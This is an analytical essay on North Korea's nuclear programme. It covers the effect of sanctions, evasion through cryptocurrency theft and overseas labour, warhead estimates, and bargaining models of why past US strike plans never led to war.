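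Secondary sanctions on banks rely on their fear of losing access to the dollar. American law doesn't govern a bank in China, but the American government controls that access. In September 2017 Donald Trump signed an order that let the Treasury cut off any foreign bank that knowingly handled significant trade with North Korea. The Treasury had already begun to shut out Bank of Dandong, a small Chinese lender near the North Korean border. The Treasury left China's largest banks alone because cutting them off would have disrupted American and world finance as well.

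The Macau case is also good evidence of how North Korea reacts to financial pressure, though it can support opposite conclusions. North Korea boycotted nuclear talks for about a year from November 2005 and tested its first bomb during that time. It returned to the talks in December 2006 and agreed to a wider deal in February 2007, while the money was still frozen. But it shut down its Yongbyon reactor only in July, the month after the United States arranged the return of the money. The freeze evidently hurt North Korea enough to make it bargain, but the United States got the shutdown only by lifting the freeze.

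### Trade, growth and hunger

North Korea publishes no trade statistics, so South Korea's trade-promotion agency, KOTRA, reconstructs them from the records of the North's trading partners. The figures are in billions of dollars and exclude trade between the two Koreas and any trade the partners did not record.

| Year | Exports | Imports |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| 2017 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| 2018 | 0.2 | 2.6 |
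| 2019 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| 2020 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2021 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 2022 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| 2023 | 0.3 | 2.4 |

Between 2016 and 2018 North Korea's recorded exports fell by about 91 per cent and its imports by about 30 per cent. Trade with China, which made up more than nine-tenths of the total, fell from about $6 billion to $2.7 billion. South Korea's central bank estimates that the North's economy shrank by 3.5 per cent in 2017 and 4.1 per cent in 2018, its worst year since the famine of the 1990s.

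The figures from 2020 onwards also reflect North Korea's decision to close its borders in January 2020 to keep out Covid-19. It reopened them only gradually over the next few years. Imports fell by about three-quarters in a single year, far more than sanctions had ever achieved, so UN sanctions don't account for the whole fall between 2016 and 2021.

The effect of sanctions is clearer in 2018 and 2019, when the full sanctions were in force and the border was open. Legal exports almost disappeared, yet by 2019 North Korea was importing about $2.7 billion more than it officially exported. It must have paid for the difference from reserves or from income that didn't appear in customs records.

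The harm to civilians is harder to measure. The resolutions allow humanitarian aid, but aid agencies had to seek exemptions for items as ordinary as metal tools, and banks often refused to transfer their money. Korea Peace Now, a campaign against the sanctions, estimated in 2019 that delays and funding shortfalls in UN aid programmes might have caused 3,968 deaths in 2018, most of them among children under five. It based the estimate on the number of people the programmes failed to reach, not on a count of deaths. In early 2019 the UN's food agencies judged that 10 million people, about 40 per cent of the population, were short of food, but this followed the worst harvest in ten years.

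The economist Yong Suk Lee used satellite images of lights at night between 1992 and 2013. When sanctions increased, Pyongyang, the manufacturing cities and the trading towns near China became brighter relative to the rest of the country. His data end before the broad bans of 2016 and 2017, but they fit Pape's argument that rulers shift the hardship onto people with no power. The UN's last foreign aid workers left in 2021 during the border closure, so there is little independent evidence for the years that followed.

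### Where the money came from instead

North Korea kept selling coal, though much less of it. Ships hid the coal's origin by transferring it to other vessels at sea or switching off their tracking signals. The UN's Panel of Experts reported one government's estimate that North Korea exported 3.7 million tonnes, worth about $370 million, in the first eight months of 2019. At that rate, the year's total would have been about a quarter of what China bought in 2016. Oil came in through similar transfers at sea, and the Panel judged in 2019 that these had grown enough to make the limits on oil ineffective.

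North Korea also earns money from workers abroad. UN sanctions required every country to send its North Korean workers home by December 2019, with few exceptions, but many never did. *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of eleven governments, estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 were working in at least 17 countries and earned the government $450 million to $800 million in 2025. The government takes 80 to 90 per cent of their wages. Between 20,000 and 70,000 of them are in China and 15,000 to 30,000 are in Russia, where some build military drones and others enter on student visas.

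These wide ranges show how uncertain the eleven governments' estimates are. Their average for Russia, $7,500 per worker a year, gives $112 million to $225 million, so at least half of the total must come from elsewhere. Computer programmers probably account for much of the rest. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team puts the pay of North Korean IT workers in Russia and China at up to $10,000 a month.

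North Korea earns more from stealing cryptocurrency than from labour. Such theft suits a sanctioned country because the thieves can move the money without a bank, and so without the American correspondent accounts that secondary sanctions depend on. They still need brokers to turn it into ordinary currency, whom governments can pursue. In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. The eleven governments put the total stolen at about $1.2 billion in 2024 and at least $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025. In November 2025 the US Treasury put it at more than $3 billion over three years.

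By 2025, theft and workers' earnings abroad had probably replaced most of the foreign currency that the bans took from North Korea. Recorded exports were about $2.6 billion lower in 2018 than in 2016. Theft in the first nine months of 2025 and a full year of workers' earnings add up to between $2.1 billion and $2.45 billion. The comparison is rough, because one enormous theft made 2025 unusual, thieves lose some of the money when they launder it, and North Korea already had workers abroad before 2017. On the other hand, stealing money costs little compared with mining coal for export.

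The war in Ukraine made Russia willing to trade openly with North Korea, which began sending it shells in 2023. In their first report, in May 2025, the eleven governments said North Korea had sent up to 9 million rounds of artillery and rocket ammunition in 2024, at least 100 ballistic missiles, and more than 14,000 troops. Russia sent air-defence equipment in return, and between March and October 2024 it supplied more than a million barrels of refined oil, over twice the annual limit. Dawn's *North Korea boosting ability to make nuclear arms* reported that in April 2026 Grossi had seen no particular sign of Russia helping with the nuclear programme itself, though Russian money and fuel can still support it.

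China's enforcement has been less consistent. China was almost the only customer for North Korea's exports, so its customs officers must have applied the bans when recorded exports collapsed in 2018. China has been more lenient about labour. It sent back between 10,000 and 20,000 North Korean workers from 2023 to 2025, but about 10,000 new ones arrived between January 2025 and January 2026, and the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team expects the number to grow.

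### Russia's veto and the team that replaced the Panel

The Panel of Experts, whose members came from eight countries including China and Russia, had investigated sanctions violations for the Security Council since 2009. UN sanctions on North Korea have no expiry date, so ending them would take a new resolution, which the United States could veto. But the Panel's mandate ran out every year unless the Council renewed it. The Panel had reported on Russia's purchases of North Korean weapons. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal while China abstained, and the Panel closed at the end of April. Russia had also wanted the Council to set an end date for the sanctions, but could not get one.

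The eleven governments set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team that October. The members are the United States, South Korea, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. They combine their intelligence with open sources, publish the names of companies and officials, and can impose their own sanctions on the people they identify. Before publishing the report on workers, they told 35 countries what it contained and gave them a chance to reply.

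The eleven governments lack the Council's authority. They cannot require a government to answer them or add a name to the UN's own list, which needs the consent of China and Russia. They admit that they cannot independently verify every media report they use. The Panel's Chinese and Russian members often delayed or weakened its findings, but their presence made the remaining findings hard to dismiss as Western propaganda. The eleven governments have urged the Council to bring the Panel back at its old strength, in a statement reprinted in Tulsa Today's *North Korea Slave Labor Trade* (2026).

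North Korea has exploited the difference. In September 2026 it called the team an American-backed "ghost group" (Hou, *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*, 2026). It also accused the team of presenting normal economic cooperation as a crime (Reuters, *North Korea says new sanctions cannot block development, KCNA reports*, 2026). The second complaint is legally weak because the Security Council banned the employment of North Koreans abroad in 2017, with Russia and China voting in favour.

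In a joint statement on 28 October 2026, the eleven governments and the European Union repeated their demand for "complete, verifiable, and irreversible denuclearization", welcomed new US, Australian and EU sanctions, and called on the Council's permanent members in particular to enforce the resolutions. The same day the US Treasury announced sanctions on ten people and one organisation connected with North Korean IT workers, according to Yonhap's *S. Korea, US, partners reaffirm N. Korea denuclearization goal, back sanctions enforcement* (2026).

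Three days later, a North Korean foreign ministry spokesman answered, "Sanctions and pressure may work on the weak but never on us," according to Reuters' *North Korea says sanctions don’t work to deny its status* (2026). Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea calls U.S.-led sanctions push a 'strategic failure'* gives a fuller statement, in which he also said that the Western countries had no means of proving that their sanctions were effective. He had a point, but North Korea can't prove that they are ineffective either.

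### What North Korea built under sanctions

In early 2016, before the Council began restricting ordinary trade, common estimates put the arsenal at ten to twenty warheads. The most quoted estimates today come from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, and from the Federation of American Scientists' *North Korean Nuclear Weapons, 2024* (2024). Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda work on both. South Korean estimates are much higher. Jung (2025), in *North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads*, reported the estimate of Lee Sang-kyu, a researcher at a defence institute in Seoul, and CNA's *South Korea estimates North Korea has up to 120 nuclear warheads* (2026) gives those of South Korea's defence minister and of Trump.

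| Date | Estimate by | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Federation of American Scientists | about 50 |
| January 2025 | SIPRI | 50 |
| November 2025 | Lee Sang-kyu | 127–150 |
| January 2026 | SIPRI | 60 |
| April 2026 | Rafael Grossi, IAEA | "a few dozen" |
| August 2026 | Donald Trump | 57 |
| August 2026 | Ahn Gyu-back, South Korea's defence minister | 80–120 |

SIPRI estimates that North Korea may have enough fissile material for at least 90 warheads but has probably assembled fewer. Its estimate has doubled since 2023, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee* (2026). Some of that rise may reflect better information, because SIPRI revises its figures every year and says the new ones replace the old.

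Plutonium accounts for little of the disagreement. It comes from one small reactor that satellites can watch, and SIPRI puts the stock at about 40 kg. The latest round of reprocessing probably added 4 to 6 kg, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea’s Yongbyon Site* (2025). Lee counts 15 to 19 plutonium weapons, which on those figures would hold only 2 to 3 kg each. That is far below the IAEA's figure of 8 kg, but within the range that critics of that figure consider possible.

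The rest of Lee's total, 115 to 131 warheads, depends on uranium and is much more uncertain. Analysts have to infer how much each plant enriches from the size of its halls and photographs North Korea chooses to release. Grossi said that any increase was "not easy to calculate" without a visit, Euronews reported.

North Korea is adding enrichment plants. Satellite images analysed by CSIS, a Washington think tank, show that construction of a new building at Yongbyon began in mid-December 2024 and that the outside was largely complete by early June 2025. In June 2026 Kim Jong Un toured what was probably the same building, now full of centrifuges, and said that the capacity to make weapons-grade material had more than doubled in five years (Davenport, 2026, *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility*). The IAEA thinks the building could hold up to 28 cascades, or linked chains of centrifuges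 (Asharq Al-Awsat, *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says*). The agency also saw signs that an annex to the plant at Kangson, near Pyongyang, had started operating in January.

VERTIC, a verification research group in London, has estimated that all this could produce about 375 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026). If the uranium is 90 per cent enriched, that is roughly 340 kg of uranium-235, or thirteen of the IAEA's significant quantities. If every hall is full and running, North Korea could then add more warheads each year from uranium alone than the ten SIPRI added to its estimate in 2025.

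### How far the sanctions contained it

Sanctions did not stop the programme, and North Korea has never looked close to giving it up under them. American intelligence agencies said in their 2026 threat assessment, quoted by DW, that the country is "committed to expanding" its missiles and warheads.

Sanctions may have delayed North Korea's programme. Controls on parts probably slowed it in the early years, when the country was still buying centrifuge materials abroad. But in 2013 two American researchers, Joshua Pollack and Scott Kemp, concluded from North Korean technical publications that the country was learning to make the main parts itself. Export controls are much less effective once a country can do this. The speed of construction since 2024 does not suggest that North Korea is waiting for foreign components.

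The most plausible success of sanctions is limiting the size of the arsenal, but whether they did so depends heavily on whose warhead count is right. The reactor plans of 1992 implied 150 to 300 warheads by now. SIPRI's estimate of 60 is far below that range, but Lee's upper estimate just reaches it. UN sanctions also don't explain why the large reactors never ran. North Korea stopped building them under the 1994 deal, twelve years before the first UN sanctions, and SIPRI finds that it still has only about a fifteenth as much plutonium as Pakistan. If anything outside the country limited its plutonium production, it was mainly that deal.

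The pause in nuclear tests might count as another limit. North Korea announced in 2018 that it had achieved its goals and would stop testing, though it later restored the test site, according to the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea’s Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs*. Fear of new UN sanctions is a weak explanation for the pause, because China and Russia have blocked them since 2022 and North Korea still has not tested. North Korea may care more about China's private displeasure.

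Trade sanctions can add very little to military deterrence against the use of a nuclear weapon. North Korea has already lost most of its legal trade, and a government deciding whether to start a nuclear war has much more to fear from the military response than from further sanctions.

People who think sanctions limited the arsenal mainly point to money. North Korea has to fund centrifuge halls, missiles and submarines from the same money as its other foreign purchases, and it had much less to spend between 2018 and 2022. When Kim met Trump in Hanoi in 2019, he asked for relief from the 2016 and 2017 sanctions in particular, which he would have been unlikely to do if they weren't hurting North Korea. On this view, the sanctions were working until Russia and the hackers provided a way round them, and the remedy is better enforcement.

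The opposing argument is that sanctions hardened the programme. Victor Cha, who worked on Korea in George W. Bush's White House, made a version of this argument in *Foreign Affairs* in 2026. On this view, broad sanctions support the regime's claim that the United States wants to strangle the country, which makes the bomb seem more necessary. They ruined the legal traders, who had the most to gain from better relations, and rewarded the parts of the state that smuggle and steal. They also gave North Korea a reason to seek closer ties with Russia. After years without legal trade, the government has little left to lose from another sanctions resolution.

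This account seems convincing about how North Korea earns its money, but less convincing about why it wants the bomb. The secret reprocessing, the large reactors and the first five nuclear tests all came before the Security Council had banned most of the country's exports. Sanctions may have made the government more stubborn, but they did not create its nuclear ambitions.

Pakistan is the closest comparison for judging whether sanctions limited North Korea's programme. It is also poor and built its bomb against the wishes of the United States, but it faced much lighter penalties. SIPRI credits Pakistan with 170 warheads 28 years after its first declared tests, and North Korea with 60 after 20 years. The gap may reflect sanctions, but it may also reflect Pakistan's far larger economy, its nuclear-armed neighbour and rival, and its four reactors making plutonium. North Korea compares better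 on uranium enrichment, where VERTIC's figure for its capacity is two to three times SIPRI's figure for Kahuta, Pakistan's best-known plant.

Comparing North Korea with itself over time removes most of those differences. If money was the constraint, production should have slowed in the lean years from 2018 to 2022 and risen once Russia started paying. The known construction fits that timing, with the Kangson annex dating from 2024 and the new plant at Yongbyon from December 2024. However, Kim had ordered an "exponential" increase in warheads at the end of 2022, before the main arms trade with Russia began, and the border was reopening at about the same time. Russian money, Kim's order or the border reopening could each explain the construction.

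Inspectors with access to the plants could tell these explanations apart. Production records and the centrifuges themselves would show when North Korea made each batch and whether halls stood half empty. Halls left half empty for lack of parts or money would be good evidence that sanctions limited the programme. Testing the hardening argument would require a record of the warhead targets Kim set before and after each round of sanctions. If the targets rose because of the sanctions, Cha's side is right, but if North Korea had already set them and reached them late, the sanctions delayed the programme somewhat.

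## Why threats against North Korea did not end in war

In 1994 the United States considered bombing Yongbyon, twelve years before North Korea's first nuclear test. It considered attacking again in later crises, when North Korea had more targets to destroy and could do more damage in return. The theory of preventive war explains why a government in that position might attack early, and helps explain why several American presidents decided not to.

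### Why a state might attack early

War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments that can foresee the result should be able to find a settlement that leaves each better off than fighting would. *Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995), examines why they sometimes fail. One reason is that governments hide or exaggerate their strength and their willingness to fight. War can also break out when nobody is bluffing. A state that is growing stronger can promise to keep to today's terms, but no higher authority can hold it to that promise once it is strong enough to demand better ones. Its rival may therefore prefer to fight while it still has the advantage.

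Suppose state A is rising and state B is declining. Let *p*₁ be A's chance of winning a war now and *p*₂ its chance later. Let *c* be what a war costs B, and let *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight both states give to the next period compared with this one. The most A can do to placate B today is to give it everything in dispute. Even then, B does better by attacking if

*δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *δ*)²

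The left side is roughly the amount of power B is about to lose, and the right side reflects the cost of war. Fearon explains that B fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept from a stronger A, even if it does not expect A to attack later. Similarly, an American president could worry about a nuclear North Korea without expecting it to bomb anyone, because it could use its weapons to extract money, drive American troops out of South Korea or deter retaliation for smaller attacks.

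A simpler version comes from Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*. Suppose that war destroys a fraction *d* of whatever is in dispute, and that A's chance of winning is about to rise by *Δ*. If both states care enough about the future, B will attack when

*Δ*(1 − *d*) > *d*

If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, A's chance of winning has to rise by more than 25 percentage points to make an attack worthwhile. If war would destroy half or more, no shift in power is large enough. Powell also describes how a state that can deter its rival may still choose war, because deterrence requires spending so much every year that a war to remove the threat looks cheaper.

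Both models assume that every state can see a shift in power coming. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that large, rapid shifts mostly come from a state's own decision to arm, which it may be able to hide. If its rivals can see the work, they can deter the state from going ahead by threatening to attack. If they can't see it, the state may be tempted to finish the weapon in secret, before they can stop it. Its rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence. Inspections can therefore expose a state that is secretly arming, but they can also protect a state that isn't, because its rivals are less likely to bomb it on suspicion.

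### A simplified test

One line of algebra gives a rough version of the choice. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers, and no government used it. An attack pays only if

*q* × *s* × *L* > *C*

Here *q* is the chance that the programme succeeds if left alone, *s* is the chance that a strike stops it, *L* is the loss from living with the result, and *C* is the expected loss from war. With *q* = 0.7, *s* = 0.5 and *L* = 100, the left side is 35, so a war is worth fighting if *C* is 20 but not if it is 60.

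*C* is the average loss across the possible outcomes of a strike. If the strike has an even chance of starting a war with a loss of 120, and otherwise causes no loss, *C* is 60. Diplomacy can change the answer by lowering *q*. A deal that cuts *q* from 0.7 to 0.3 reduces the left side to 15, so even the war with a loss of 20 becomes a mistake.

Secrecy makes governments worry that *q* is higher than it looks, which is the danger Debs and Monteiro describe. But it also lowers *s*, since pilots cannot bomb a plant that nobody has found. Invading troops can search the whole country, but at a much higher *C*.

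### June 1994

The crisis became acute when North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor, after the United States had warned it not to do so without inspectors present. Reprocessing the fuel would have yielded plutonium for five or six bombs, and American intelligence agencies already thought it more likely than not that North Korea had one or two.

William Perry, the defence secretary, had ordered a plan to destroy Yongbyon with cruise missiles and F-117 stealth aircraft. His assistant secretary, Ashton Carter, later told the Senate in *Testimony of Ashton B. Carter re WMD Developments on the Korean Peninsula* that the Pentagon was very confident it could destroy the reactor, entomb the plutonium and avoid spreading radiation downwind. Carter thought the strike would set North Korea back "many years".

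Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, was less hopeful than Carter. "No one thought that this would stop the North Korean nuclear weapons program," he said in an interview quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The time a US president considered bombing a nuclear facility — but blinked* (2025). He understood the aim as hurting North Korea enough to bring it back to the negotiating table. Carter was talking about delaying the programme and Gallucci about stopping it, so both could be right. In the test, a strike that delays the programme by several years has some value, but less than one that ends it.

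On 16 June Perry and two generals went to the White House to brief President Clinton. Perry later wrote that they were offering a choice between a "disastrous" option, letting North Korea build an arsenal, and an "unpalatable" one, risking a non-nuclear war to prevent it. North Korea had an army of about a million and hundreds of artillery pieces hidden near the border, within range of Seoul. Pentagon planners thought a second Korean war could cause up to a million military and civilian casualties, according to the Washington Examiner. iNFOnews cites a narrower estimate, from Don Oberdorfer's history *The Two Koreas*, of 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in the first three months.

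The planners expected to win a war. The American commander in Korea, General Gary Luck, thought that a North Korean bomb or two would add to the deaths without changing the outcome. But the planners did not expect a strike on Yongbyon to stay limited. Dawn's *Clinton almost attacked N.Korea* reported that Perry and Ashton Carter wrote in 2002 of the war that "probably would have followed".

If the harm from a war was 120 in the invented units, and war was at least as likely as not, *C* was 60 or more. With *q* at 0.7 and *L* at 100, a strike would have been worthwhile only if its chance of stopping the programme was above 86 per cent. Gallucci's account suggests that officials put the chance far lower. Nobody can measure *L*, so a president who thought a nuclear North Korea would be a much greater disaster could still have judged a strike worthwhile.

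South Korea would have suffered most of the damage from a war. Its defence minister, Rhee Byong Tae, told Perry in April that another war would leave the country "totally wiped out", according to American records published by the National Security Archive (2014). Perry assured him that the United States would not start one, but said that the allies should not invite an attack by being weak. If Rhee was right, the damage to South Korea would have been well above the level at which, in Powell's model, no future shift in power justifies fighting.

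Accounts differ on how close the United States came to attacking. In *Kim's Nuclear Gamble*, Perry told PBS's Frontline that "we were willing to risk war". However, the Los Angeles Times' *Former Defense Secretary William Perry on why we didn’t go to war* (2017) reports that he decided against the strike because he expected North Korea to retaliate against the South. At the June meeting he was going through the plan for defending South Korea. He also wanted to send reinforcements, which he told PBS would greatly reduce casualties if the North invaded. Clinton therefore seems to have been closer to sending troops and seeking sanctions than to ordering a strike.

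Former president Jimmy Carter interrupted the briefing by calling from Pyongyang. Kim Il Sung had offered to freeze the work at Yongbyon, and Carter was about to announce the terms live on CNN. Clinton's officials were furious, but Clinton accepted the offer, which led to the Agreed Framework that October. In terms of the test, the offer lowered *q* when *C* was already too high.

According to Frontline's *William Perry*, Perry credits what he calls coercive diplomacy, meaning negotiation backed by a credible military threat. North Korea made its offer as American pressure peaked, which supports his view. But North Korea was also threatening the United States, and it was about to gain two power reactors and direct talks with Washington. The danger of war probably pushed both governments towards a bargain, and it is hard to say which yielded more.

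### Less to gain and more to lose

The next chance to attack came after October 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret and the 1994 deal collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors and prepared to reprocess the fuel it had stored since 1994. Perry warned on Frontline that there were "months, not years" to act before the problem passed a point of no return. In March 2003 Ashton Carter told Frontline he feared it might already be too late for talks.

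A strike could have done less in early 2003 than in 1994. American officials did not know where all the enrichment equipment was, and bombing the reactor would not destroy fuel that North Korea had already moved. North Korea could still shell Seoul with its artillery. The United States was also preparing to invade Iraq, which left fewer forces for a second war.

The Diplomat's *How North Korea Deterred an American Invasion in 2002* (2024) credits North Korea's conventional forces with sparing it the fate of Yugoslavia, Iraq and Libya, all much weaker targets. This fits the evidence from 1994, when American officials worried mainly about North Korean artillery and infantry. But North Korea also had a defence treaty with China, and South Korea opposed a war, so the comparison doesn't prove that conventional forces made the difference. Still, North Korea had a strong deterrent against invasion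 before it tested a nuclear bomb, which weakens the argument that it needed one to survive.

In 2006, as North Korea prepared to launch a long-range missile, Perry and Ashton Carter publicly urged the Bush administration to destroy it on its launch pad, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. A single missile above ground is an easy target, but North Korea could have built another. The administration did not take up the idea. North Korea launched the missile in July, and it appears to have failed. Carter and Perry acknowledged this in *The Case for a Preemptive Strike on North Korea's Missiles* but repeated their proposal. North Korea tested its first nuclear device three months after the launch.

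By 2017 the programme had produced far more than an attacker could reliably find. On 4 July North Korea launched its first missile powerful enough to reach the American mainland, according to the Pulitzer Center's *The Risk of Nuclear War with North Korea* (2017). Donald Trump had vowed to prevent this. The introduction to *Hinge Points*, the nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker's history of the programme, recounts how Trump's advisers then debated a "bloody nose" strike, a limited attack meant to frighten Kim Jong Un without starting a war.

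A limited attack would have left most of the weapons intact, so the plan depended entirely on how Kim reacted. Victor Cha objected at the time that if Kim was too reckless to be deterred by America's whole arsenal, there was no reason to think a small strike would deter him from hitting back. One reply was that Kim might doubt American resolve rather than American power, and that a strike would remove that doubt. But testing this idea would have meant risking an attack on Seoul.

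The table applies the test to the three crises. The numbers are again invented, and only the direction in which they change is based on evidence.

| Crisis | *q* | *s* | *L* | *q* × *s* × *L* | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 100 | 35 | 60 |
| 2002–03 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 100 | 27 | 70 |
| 2017 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 150 | 15 | 200 |

By 2017 American cities had come within range of North Korean missiles, which gave Washington a stronger motive to attack. But by then North Korea had hidden or dispersed many of its weapons and could retaliate with a nuclear one. A strike was therefore worth less, even though the danger it was meant to remove had grown. This suggests that the best time to attack a programme is near its beginning, when other governments know least about whether it will succeed. Even that may have been too late in North Korea's case, because it could retaliate with artillery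 before it had a reactor.

### Why North Korea did not give way

A government that wants to deter an attack can station its forces, state its threat and wait, but to compel another state to disarm, it has to set a deadline and act if the deadline passes. The target can stall, give up something minor or take a step too small to justify a war. Over more than two decades, North Korea unloaded its fuel, left the NPT, reprocessed plutonium, tested a bomb and built longer-range missiles. Each step added a little to *L*, while the harm a war would do stayed enormous.

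Clinton said in 1993 that North Korea could not be allowed to develop a bomb, and George W. Bush said in 2003 that he would not tolerate one. Neither was necessarily bluffing when he spoke. The United States did not carry out these warnings mainly because each time it had to choose between accepting one more step in North Korea's programme and starting a war over it, and accepting the step always looked better.

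North Korea had reason to discount the warnings in any case. In Fearon's model, a warning that a government can give without risk or sacrifice does not show whether it would fight, because a government that was bluffing would have the same reason to sound tough. In July 1914, for example, German leaders dismissed Russian warnings as bluster. To be believed, a government has to do something that a less determined one would avoid, such as mobilising troops, stationing them abroad or making a public commitment that would be humiliating to break.

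Military signals meant to prevent a war in Korea could also start one. Perry's reinforcements would have shown that the United States was serious, and would have saved lives if the North invaded, but they might also have looked like preparations to attack and given North Korea a reason to strike before they arrived. Military threats can also disrupt negotiations. Dick Cheney, defence secretary under George H. W. Bush, worried that talk of military action would jeopardise the diplomatic effort, according to records released by the National Security Archive.

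Even a believable threat may fail if the target fears that complying will invite further demands. Fearon gives the example of Finland, which refused in 1939 to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it feared that Stalin would use the advantage to demand more. The refusal led to war. North Korea faced a similar problem, since the weapons it would have to surrender were also its means of resisting the next demand. Gallucci thought North Korea might prefer "the uncertainty of a conflict to the certainty of enormous concessions".

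Powell adds that bargaining of this kind breaks down when a single concession causes a large jump in power. Surrendering an entire arsenal would cause such a jump, but shutting one reactor would not. This may be why threats and offers have sometimes led North Korea to accept a freeze but never to disarm.

### How each side deters the other now

Once North Korea had nuclear weapons, American policy in practice aimed to prevent their use. A 1953 treaty commits the United States to defend South Korea, where it keeps troops. The United States also promises to answer a nuclear attack on South Korea as it would an attack on itself, which strategists call extended deterrence. The Trump and Biden administrations both stated in policy documents that the Kim regime would not survive using a nuclear weapon, as the Quincy Institute's *From Punishment to Denial* notes.

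The American threat to retaliate if North Korea attacks South Korea is easier to believe than the earlier demands to disarm. North Korea can comply by not attacking, and an attack on Seoul would do so much harm that the United States would have a strong reason to respond. But North Korea might then destroy an American city, so South Koreans have to wonder whether an American president would accept that risk for them.

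The Washington Declaration of April 2023 was meant to reassure South Korea. Biden agreed to consult South Korea about any use of nuclear weapons in Korea, though the American president alone still decides. The two countries also created a Nuclear Consultative Group to plan together, including how South Korean conventional forces would support American nuclear operations. South Korea restated its commitment to the NPT. In July 2023 American nuclear-armed submarines resumed visits to South Korea, which had stopped in the 1980s.

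South Korea has its own conventional strategy, the Three-Axis System, which grew out of two North Korean attacks in 2010. Under one part, the Kill Chain, South Korea would destroy nuclear and missile sites if an attack seemed imminent. Under the second, it would retaliate massively and try to kill Kim, and under the third, it would shoot down incoming missiles.

North Korea changed its nuclear doctrine partly in response to these threats. Its 2013 law stressed retaliation, but a September 2022 law allows nuclear use if an attack, even a non-nuclear one, on its leadership, its nuclear command or other important targets appears imminent. It also allows nuclear use to keep a war from spreading or dragging on. If an attack endangers the command system, the law calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike, presumably to make killing Kim pointless.

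The two strategies work badly together in a crisis because each Korea plans to attack if it thinks the other is about to. Powell shows how an advantage in going first can undermine peace. Suppose attacking first, rather than being attacked first, raises a state's chance of winning by 30 percentage points. If war destroys a fifth of what is at stake, no peaceful division is stable, because 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 is more than 0.2. If war destroys two-fifths, peace can hold, because 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 is less than 0.4.

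A nuclear war would be so destructive that neither side has a reason to start one on an ordinary day. In a crisis, though, a leader who believes war is coming anyway compares striking first with striking second, not with peace. Fearon uses the same reasoning to make a more cautious claim. He thinks first-strike advantages rarely cause wars alone, but leave less room to settle an existing dispute.

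Opinion polls have for years found that most South Koreans favour their country having its own bomb. Supporters argue that Kim would find a South Korean threat to avenge Seoul more believable than an American one, especially when American presidents complain about the cost of the alliance. President Lee Jae-myung has rejected the idea. Opponents point out that South Korea would have to break or leave the NPT, could face sanctions that would hurt its trade-dependent economy far more than they hurt North Korea's, and might lose the American protection it was trying to supplement. Much the same pressures led South Korea to abandon its plans for a bomb in the 1970s.

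By building a bomb, South Korea would also create the danger that Fearon describes, with the roles reversed. North Korea would see its rival about to grow stronger and would have a reason to attack before the weapon was ready. South Korea would have to rely on the American guarantee until then, although doubt about that guarantee is the main argument for building the bomb. A more limited option is to acquire civilian enrichment and reprocessing plants, for which Washington expressed support in late 2025. This would not break the treaty, and it would shorten the time South Korea needed to build a weapon.

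### Twenty years without nuclear use

North Korea has not used a nuclear weapon in the twenty years since its first nuclear test, either because deterrence works or because it never wanted to. The Quincy Institute reports a consensus among experts that North Korea is unlikely to seek war, given how badly it is outmatched. In 2023 South Korea's defence budget was about $48 billion, roughly twice the estimated size of North Korea's whole economy. This imbalance helps deter North Korea, so the two explanations overlap.

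The record is also too short to rule out a serious risk. If the chance of nuclear use were *r* in every year, the chance of twenty years without it would be (1 − *r*)²⁰. That is 82 per cent if the yearly risk is 1 per cent, and 54 per cent if it is 3 per cent. Yet a yearly risk of 3 per cent, continued for fifty years, gives a 78 per cent chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon. The yearly risk would have to be above about 14 per cent for the chance of twenty years without nuclear use to fall below 5 per cent.

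Even this calculation assumes that every year is alike, but North Korea's arsenal, doctrine and missiles have all changed since 2006. Louis René Beres argues in JURIST's *North Korea Is Not Venezuela* (2026) that nobody can assign a meaningful probability to a nuclear war between the two countries because there are no past cases to count. He is right that no reliable estimate exists, but the calculation can still show how little twenty years without nuclear use proves.

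North Korea has not invaded the South since the 1953 armistice, and for most of that time it had no nuclear weapons. The conventional strength of the US-South Korean alliance and the American guarantee to defend the South deserve much of the credit, although their effect is hard to separate from that of North Korea's own weakness.

Deterrence works on people deciding whether to attack. It offers little protection against a computer error, a mechanical fault or a hacker, all of which Beres lists as possible causes of war. He also warns of miscalculation by rational leaders who want to avoid war. The 2022 law increases this risk, because an automatic response leaves less time to discover that a warning was wrong. South Korea's threat to kill Kim also increases it, because he may think he has to launch quickly or not at all.

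Deterrence has not prevented smaller attacks either. In 2010 North Korea sank the South Korean warship *Cheonan*, killing 46 sailors, and later shelled the island of Yeonpyeong. South Korean artillery fired back, but neither South Korea nor the United States followed with a larger strike, because both feared a wider war. According to the Quincy Institute, South Korea even dropped a plan to broadcast propaganda into the North and sought secret talks.

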